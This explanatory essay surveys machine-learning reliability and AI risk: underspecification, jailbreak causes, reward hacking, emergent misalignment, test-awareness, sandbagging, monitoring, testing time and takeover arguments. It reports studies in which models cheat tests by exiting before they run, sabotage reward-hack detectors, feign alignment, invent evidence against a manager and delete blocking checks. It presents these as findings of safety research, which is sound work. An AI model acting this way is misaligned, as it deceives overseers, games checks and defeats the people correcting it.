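D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar test data but behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is the standard epidemic model, in which each infected person infects $b$ others a day at first and a share $g$ of the infected recover each day, so early cases grow at a rate of $b-g$. Suppose health officials measure that rate as 0.2 a day. The values $b=0.3$ and $g=0.1$ fit the data, and so do $b=0.5$ and $g=0.3$. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 9%. Counting more cases in the first weeks won't show which pair is right, because early growth depends only on $b-g$.

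D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start and run the training. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary test pictures, but their scores varied more on pictures with changes such as pixelation. Detectors of diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Ordinary test scores would give a hospital using that camera little help in choosing between the detectors.

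Training often produces models that rely on what *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) calls shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail in other conditions. A classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on and miss a cow on a beach. One pneumonia detector learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal marker on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to guess the diagnosis.

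Attackers can also exploit some of these rules, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) shows why. The researchers gave pictures new labels at random, then altered the pixels almost invisibly until an existing classifier assigned them the new labels. To a person, the altered pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures labelled about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 10% for guessing. The alterations must have contained patterns that are associated with real cats but that people don't notice.

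A classifier that relies on fragile patterns in its training data is accurate until something disturbs those patterns, which a new camera might do accidentally and an attacker can do deliberately. Different models trained on the same data also tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a picture that fools one will often fool another. An attacker can therefore test pictures on their own copy before using them against the target.

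### Capability reaches further than safety training

Language models have a related problem with refusals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces successful jailbreaks to two causes. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but for some requests the first two conflict with the third, and training has not settled which should take priority. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than the safety examples do, so a model may understand a request in a form it has had little practice refusing.

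Attacks based on these causes succeeded on every request in a collection from the developers' own red-teaming of GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the time. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem, because more pretraining widens what a model can understand without widening the range of safety examples. They concluded that safety methods must be as sophisticated as the capabilities they are meant to control.

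Both causes can also produce accidents. Someone who words an innocent question oddly may get dangerous advice that the model would have withheld if they had asked in the usual way. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of competing objectives in which nobody asks for anything harmful. Doctors at an overcrowded hospital are waiting for an assistant to summarise patient records, and the assistant could save time by uploading the confidential records to an outside service. Chen and colleagues ran 21 agents through scenarios of this kind and found that misaligned actions were common across them. Language models wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, with some human checking, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a real hospital.

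Later work suggests that safety training can be fragile as well as narrow. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened a model's refusals. A company could weaken its own model's refusals in this way while training it to fill in forms. Adding good examples earlier in training also has limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which training on documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's test results in situations close to those in the documents, but not in more realistic ones.

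### Rewards that measure only part of the job

Reward hacking is easiest to understand in a coding task. Suppose a model has to write a program to solve a hard problem, and a checker awards 1 point if it records no failed tests. One common training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model make several attempts and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Seven are honest but wrong, and score 0. The eighth tells the computer to quit and report success before any test has run, so the checker finds no failures and gives it a 1. The average score is 0.125. The cheating attempt is 0.875 above average and each honest attempt is 0.125 below, so training makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely. Once all eight attempts cheat, they all score 1, so none is better than average and the model stops learning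 from this problem. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models that discovered such tricks were cheating nearly every time by the end of 24 training steps.

The accident happens when somebody gets a program that passed its tests but doesn't work. For misuse, it matters whether practice at beating one checker helps a model beat others when a person tells it to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. After fine-tuning on some exploits, models from Alibaba's Qwen family became better at exploits they had not trained on, but only when someone explicitly asked them to cheat. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models cheated more whether or not anyone asked. The training therefore made both families more useful to a person who wanted to cheat.

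### Bad code and bad character

Training a model to write insecure code can also make it behave badly outside coding. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports an experiment that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. The users in the examples hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers praised Nazis and others contained dangerous medical advice. This spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

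To test whether any fine-tuning on code would have the same effect, Betley and colleagues repeated the training with secure code, and then with the same insecure code but with requests saying that it was for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, reports that neither version had the effect, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models. It seemed to matter whether the answer betrayed the user.

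Betley and colleagues also compared the model with one they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model was much more likely to refuse such requests, even though it volunteered harmful opinions. So a model can become more dangerous to an innocent user without becoming willing to help a criminal. In another version, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger. The broad misalignment then appeared only with the trigger, so tests without it would have missed the problem.

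Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each set. Models became broadly misaligned when trained on wrong answers but not when trained on correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect also appeared when the reasoning model o3-mini was trained by reinforcement learning with higher scores for wrong answers. Because a score contains much less information than thousands of written answers, Wang and colleagues suspected that the model already had some representation of a badly behaved character and that training only had to bring it out.

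They looked for this character with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the behaviour.

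Wang and colleagues point out that such training data could arrive by accident, if a developer fails to remove wrong answers from a dataset, or by design, if an attacker submits wrong but harmless-looking answers through a company's fine-tuning service. In their mixtures, 25% wrong health advice or 75% insecure code was enough to cause mild misalignment on their questions. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%. Chen and colleagues would call all emergent misalignment misuse, because the model has been compromised before anyone uses it. That seems wrong when the cause is a careless developer, although an attacker could produce the same flaw in the model.

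### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic partly answered the objection that hardly any developer would train a model on 6,000 examples of treacherous code. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used coding tasks from the company's real training of Claude, chosen because a model could cheat on them. The researchers either first trained a model on invented documents that described the cheats or described the cheats in the prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded only passing the tests.

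Once the model learned to cheat, its misalignment increased on all the researchers' tests. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be aligned. It also cooperated with malicious actors in the test scenarios. Nobody had rewarded sabotage or helping criminals, but the developer's accidental fault in the scoring made the model more willing to assist misuse.

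Preventing the cheating also kept misalignment from spreading to other behaviour. Ordinary safety training with human ratings only partly worked, because the model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in agent tasks. A wider variety of safety examples helped. Another remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. One interpretation is that a model that cheats with permission is less likely to generalise from cheating to being the kind of AI that does bad things.

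*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, supports the idea in fine-tuning. In three settings, adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts substantially reduced emergent misalignment when the model was later used without that sentence.

### Other laboratories get mixed results

Anthropic did not release its training tasks or the model, so outsiders had to rebuild the experiment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (March 2026), describes an attempt to do so at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and three coding cheats. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them under most settings, even though the prompt included an instruction not to. But the average misalignment rate was only 4.0% to 6.4% in the worst runs.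 When the models learned about the cheats from invented documents instead, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The Olmo models' average misalignment rates were between 5.7% and 12.8%.

Much of the increase came from one test, in which an assistant at a trading firm can invent evidence against a human manager. The assistant learns that the board will expand the AI trading program if one more manager is caught breaking the rules. An Olmo model invented evidence in 65% of trials, but gave misaligned answers to general questions like those of Betley and colleagues only 2.5% of the time. Golechha and colleagues had also replaced the original automatic judges, which sometimes mislabeled confused text from small models as evil plans.

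They also found that training on the invented documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic reported no such increase. Training on thousands of pages about reward hacking may therefore have caused some of the misalignment. The prompted version avoids this problem, but models' instructions rarely include a list of cheats.

Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that described the cheats. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. As a further control, they used a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed. Inoculation prompting brought misalignment in the cheating models back to about the level of models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues had found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting in a smaller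 test with one run per prompt.

Wang and colleagues found a third outcome when they studied reward hacking on real coding problems. Their model scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Results may differ across studies because of the models, the variety of cheats, or what each laboratory counted as misalignment. Null results are also less likely to be published, so the effect probably looks more reliable in the literature than it is.

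Misalignment didn't vary consistently with model size either. The larger Olmo model was more misaligned than the smaller one when the prompt described the cheats, but less misaligned when the documents described them. In a version that combined both methods by mistake, misalignment in the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model decreased. Finding both sabotage and cooperation with criminals in one model is evidence that they can have a common cause in that model. It is weak evidence about whether both will increase in the next, more capable model, because these experiments change a model's training and mostly hold its capability fixed.

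### Repairs that hide the problem

Emergent misalignment looked easy to remove as well as easy to create. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced them to 0.5%.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated this kind of repair with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then did well on the standard questions, but it still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained something reminiscent of the insecure code, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

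Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. With a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with the coding format, compared with 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with that format. Wang and colleagues had needed much more insecure code to see any misalignment, but they tested without the coding format.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the user was bored on a road trip. This works like the backdoors that attackers plant through data poisoning, except that the trigger is a common subject of conversation. Someone talking about fishing could set it off by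 accident, and an attacker who worked out the pattern could use it deliberately.

Inoculation prompting also left triggers. A prompt that resembled the inoculation sentence could bring out the misalignment, even if it meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the insecure code for teaching, a control that had seemed safe in the original study, and found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the questions included cues from that training. Misalignment was less common but still occurred when the model trained on its own answers or on examples with written reasoning, both of which are closer to what Anthropic does. Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up "small-scale and artificial", and the repairs did reduce misalignment even when a cue was present. Still, a developer whose tests find no misalignment can't assume that the repair has removed the flaw.

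Other researchers have tried to protect models before the bad training starts. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. In conversation, the model agreed with this, even when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour that they were supposed to break. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with another form of early protection, against training on risky advice. The misalignment rate on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.41 to 0.17, so about one answer in six was still misaligned.

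### Do models learn to want high scores?

Paul Christiano, who helped introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has drawn an alarming conclusion from results like these. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a "high risk" of AI taking over within three years, meaning that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. He would put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he expects them to be more careful and considers any such number subjective. He was speaking for himself, not OpenAI.

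Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures when 80,000 Hours republished them, summarised the argument about training as follows. Present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If a task is hard enough, taking over the grading may be the surest way to a good score. People would then be an obstacle, because they could take it back. Christiano sees an early form of this in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he also described training on human ratings, a method he helped introduce, as "extremely difficult to scale" and likely to break down at some point.

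In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shares much of this worry but questions whether the scenario has to end as described. An AI might take its reward and lose interest in further control. It might decide that a takeover is too risky, or people might notice before the damage was irreversible. Christiano has also changed his own estimates. In September, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Gizmodo figures repeated in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

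The experiments leave room for other explanations of what the models learned. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model with only three cheats available will memorise them, and that it would need a much greater variety to develop a general tendency to seek reward. The toxic persona found by Wang and colleagues suggests a change of character rather than a tendency to seek a high score. A model that sought only a high score would have no reason to praise Nazis in reply to an idle question, or to help malicious actors unless doing so raised its score. Yet the model in Anthropic's study cooperated with malicious actors without any obvious score to gain. Christiano is concerned with more powerful systems trained on a much broader range of tasks, where score-seeking might be rewarded more consistently than it was in a few dozen steps of training on coding tasks.

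## Why does the speed of progress matter, and not only the level reached?

Developers could tolerate many of these flaws if they had ten years to look for them before building anything more powerful. The claim that more capable AI is more dangerous is easy to confuse with the claim that faster progress is more dangerous. An assistant that can break into a server can do more harm than one that only reads web pages, whether it makes a mistake or a thief directs it, and that would be true even if its developers had taken a century to build it. When capabilities change quickly, testers also have less time to find the flaws in each model, and everyone else has less time to prepare for what it can do. Someone could accept the first claim and still reject the second, perhaps because they expect AI to speed up testing as much as development.

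### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a company releases a new model every 12 weeks, and each release brings 1,000 flaws that earlier models didn't have. Testers work on the model for the whole 12 weeks and remove the remaining flaws at a continuous rate of 10% a week. After $t$ weeks, the number left is

$$N(t)=1000\,e^{-0.1t}.$$

A release tested for 12 weeks still has about 301 flaws, and one tested for six weeks has about 549. On a 12-week cycle the company makes 4.33 releases a year, so about 1,305 unfixed flaws reach the public. On a six-week cycle it makes 8.67 releases a year, and about 4,756 unfixed flaws reach the public, 3.6 times as many.

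That factor depends heavily on assuming that a six-week release brings as many new flaws as a 12-week one. If the company is only dividing the same year's work into smaller releases, each might bring 500 new flaws. About 274 of those would survive six weeks of testing, and the yearly total would be 1.8 times that of the 12-week cycle. Shorter testing alone therefore accounts for a factor of 1.8, and the other factor of two comes from assuming that the company changes twice as much in a year. A company that doubled its rate of progress but kept testing for 12 weeks would release twice as many flaws a year.

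No developer knows how many flaws its models have, but real testing often has diminishing returns of this kind. A team that runs 250,000 trials a week needs 12 weeks to run three million, which leaves a 5% chance of missing a failure that happens once in a million uses. In six weeks it runs half as many trials, and that chance rises to 22%. Either period is ample for finding a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. A shorter testing cycle therefore mostly lets through rare flaws, which heavy use or an attacker can still trigger.

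The illustration stops at release, but developers keep repairing the models they host themselves. At the same repair rate of 10% a week, a flaw that survived to release would stay in public use for another ten weeks on average. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded keep their flaws.

### Abilities that nobody predicted

Extra weeks of testing help only if testers know what to look for. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, notes that a language model's overall prediction loss falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power, but particular skills can appear abruptly. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80% right.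 So a company can be fairly sure that a larger model will be better without knowing what it will be better at, and the trained model may have an ability that none of the company's tests cover.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. The score is then

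$$p^{10},$$

which is 0.6% when $p$ is 0.6 and 35% when $p$ is 0.9. The skill has grown steadily, but the score seems to come from nowhere. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a slope. They also found that over 92% of the sudden abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

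Measuring a model's success at each step of a task helps forecasters more than it helps victims, because real harm often occurs only when every step succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a 32-step simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones". If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 90% success rate on each step would complete the attack about 3% of the time, while one with a 98% success rate would complete it about 52% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Testers who had measured the separate steps in earlier models might have expected this result, but those who had recorded only completed attacks would have had little warning.

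Later work has not settled how many jumps come from the scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that models stayed at chance level on some tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Schaeffer and other colleagues reported the same year that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend partly on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer. Researchers can probably forecast many abilities if they choose the right measure beforehand, but they can't choose one for an ability they haven't thought of.

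People also find new abilities in models already on sale. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed a wider range of such additions, including tools and programs that let a model work through a task in stages. Most improved test results as much as training with over five times the computing power would have.

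A pre-release test measures what the model could do with the prompts, tools and budget the testers gave it. If someone later builds better tools, customers may give the model tasks that nobody tested it on, and criminals may get help that the testers had reported it could not give. The developer then has to test the model again, even though its parameters haven't changed.

### Tests that models outgrow

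Tests take time to build, and models now quickly match or beat human scores on them. When researchers at Facebook AI introduced the testing platform Dynabench in 2020, they estimated that computers had taken about 18 years to match people at reading the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection, but only about a year to beat people on GLUE, a set of language tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to build a measure that would last longer. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks of many lengths, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve passes through 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that at the measure's launch in March 2025, the best models succeeded less than 10% of the time on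 tasks longer than about four hours. That December, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The estimate's range extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from too little test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By May 2026, little more than a year after the launch, the measure had begun to run out of hard tasks, and METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

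At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.5's time horizon was only 27 minutes. The choice of success rate matters because some users need more reliability than others. An accountancy firm that can't undo a mistake may need a model to be right nearly every time. An attacker who can try again may be content to succeed half the time, so a new model can be useful to attackers well before ordinary businesses should depend on it.

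AISI had a similar experience with its cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the revised trend, and by May they were completing nearly all of the longest tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's researchers said that without the limit, the models would have succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

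METR (2026) also had trouble with a different kind of study, which measured how much AI speeds up programmers by comparing tasks done with and without it. Programmers withheld from the study the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR concluded that its estimate of the benefit was probably too low and that the problem would grow as models improved.

AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about risks and remedies arrives slowly, which leaves governments in what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Officials may impose rules that turn out to be useless if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. AI was also moving too fast for an annual survey, so Bengio, Clare and Carina Prunkl published an early update to the report in October 2025, in an article listed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*.

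### Models that recognise a test

A test can also stop working because the model recognises it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published around the start of December 2026, warned that more capable models are better at spotting made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem planted. A setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI added that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for its successor.

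In one study, OpenAI's researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the researchers' explanation that models often misjudged what the test was for. Models respected the warnings in only 23% of attempts when they took it for a test of resistance to prompt injection, compared with 61% when they guessed its purpose correctly. The sample was small, and the researchers matched tests to real cases only roughly. The test still had some value, because models that did better on it tended to do better in real use.

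Anthropic raised a further possibility in its 2026 risk report, which Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarised. A model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether it could do serious harm if someone directed it to. It might do so on a person's instructions or because of its own misaligned aims. Either way, the testers would set their safeguards for a weaker model than the one they had.

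When pre-release tests are less reliable, developers depend more on monitoring agents in use, often with a second language model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI has checked how well such monitoring can work during its tests of new models. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A company uses the same kind of monitor to catch an agent that deletes the wrong folder and one that is obeying a hidden instruction, so weaker monitoring adds to both accident and misuse risk.

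### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders cannot easily judge how fast AI developers are moving, because developers keep their newest models and most of their data private. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and examining internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development.

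METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result varied with the data and method used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a small blog, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

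METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from expanding its computing power faster than before. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff had given them little thought and a speedup for one employee is not the same as a speedup for the company.

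The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project and had little confidence in that conclusion.

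Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

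McCandlish's second reason has some merit, because if every laboratory copied whatever is speeding up Anthropic, there would be less time for testing everywhere. But accepting it lets the company with the most to gain from going fast decide how much the public learns about its speed. METR compared Anthropic's August public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone who planned from the public version would have expected more time than they had.

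Some critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Mother Jones reported that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access, and that one co-author received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR has since changed its rules to require a researcher in that position to withdraw. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they let it use their models for free. A sceptic of runaway AI progress wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by its findings, also called for much more and better public evidence.

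If the report's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes in one year the progress that used to take two. Testers working at their old speed would have half as long to test each step forward. METR did not measure how fast Anthropic's testers work, so it is unknown how well they have kept up.

### How long defenders have

A new ability usually appears first in a few companies' models, behind refusals, filters and checks on customers. Banks, hospitals and software companies then have some time to prepare for its misuse before it becomes available without those safeguards. How much time they have depends largely on prices and on how far open-weight models lag behind.

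In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on a test of advanced science questions had fallen by a factor of about 40 a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $1,000 worth of attempts would cost $25 a year later. Lower prices also increase accidents, because more people use models for more things and run into their rare failures more often.

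Open-weight models matter more for misuse, since anyone with the right hardware can remove their safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate the models of 2026 and rest on benchmarks, which developers can train towards, so the lag in real attacks may be longer. In 2026, AISI warned that there was only a "short period" to prepare before the cyber abilities of the most advanced models might become available without the same protections, according to *Modelele AI au încercat să păcălească sistemele de securitate*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that recounts a story in The Sun.

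Suppose a hospital needs six months to approve and install a major software update, and open-weight models are four months behind those of the leading companies. If the hospital starts when a leading company announces a new hacking ability, it will be exposed for two months. If the leading companies then double their pace while open-weight developers stay four months behind, the hospital still has four months to prepare for each new ability, but the same few technicians have to deal with twice as many each year.

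A developer can lengthen that period by warning defenders while a model is still internal. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so the public may not learn of a new ability until months after it exists. A hospital benefits from those months only if someone tells its software suppliers what to fix.

### Does speed help the defenders too?

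Developers can also use AI to test and repair things faster. If AI let the testers in the invented example remove flaws at 20% a week instead of 10%, six weeks of testing would leave 301 flaws out of 1,000, the same as 12 weeks did before. A company that was only dividing its work into smaller releases would let through no more flaws a year than it used to. A company that was also making twice as much progress would let through twice as many instead of 3.6 times as many. To cancel the whole increase, the testers would have to remove flaws at about 32% a week, more than three times their original rate.

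Some defensive work has become faster. At the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the competitors' automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in software and patched 43 of them. OpenAI now gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour in its models. The agents can change a task, see how the model responds and adapt their next attempt, much as an attacker would. They have caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked them and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

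Defenders must also fix the flaws they find, however. Dubiński and colleagues found that retraining a language model may hide a fault instead of removing it. The hospital's approval process takes just as long even if a patch was written in an hour. Attackers can use the same tools to look for vulnerabilities, so defenders gain most if they get those tools first and have time to use them.

Observers also disagree about whether progress is still accelerating. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of *reasoning models*, which write out their thinking before they answer, so the speed-up could reflect a single change in method. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly above METR's existing trend at 50% reliability and about on it at 80%.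 Zvi Mowshowitz is convinced that progress is accelerating, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he conceded that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. OpenAI's November 2026 study of itself found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Mother Jones judged that this study contained richer data than the report on Anthropic.

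METR's result for one company may therefore not apply to the whole industry. But even if progress is not accelerating, testers can run short of time if it is fast compared with their work. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the length of the longest tasks the best models could manage doubled about every 3.5 months for the models of 2024 and 2025, half of METR's original estimate of seven months. If that pace held steady, the length would grow by about 70% during 12 weeks of testing, compared with about 30% at the older pace.

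## Why do developers who see the danger still cut corners on both?

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected the woman early enough to stop. According to them, Uber's engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

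The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a more complicated account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software did detect the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It wasn't designed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop within Uber's braking limits. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried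 about false alarms.

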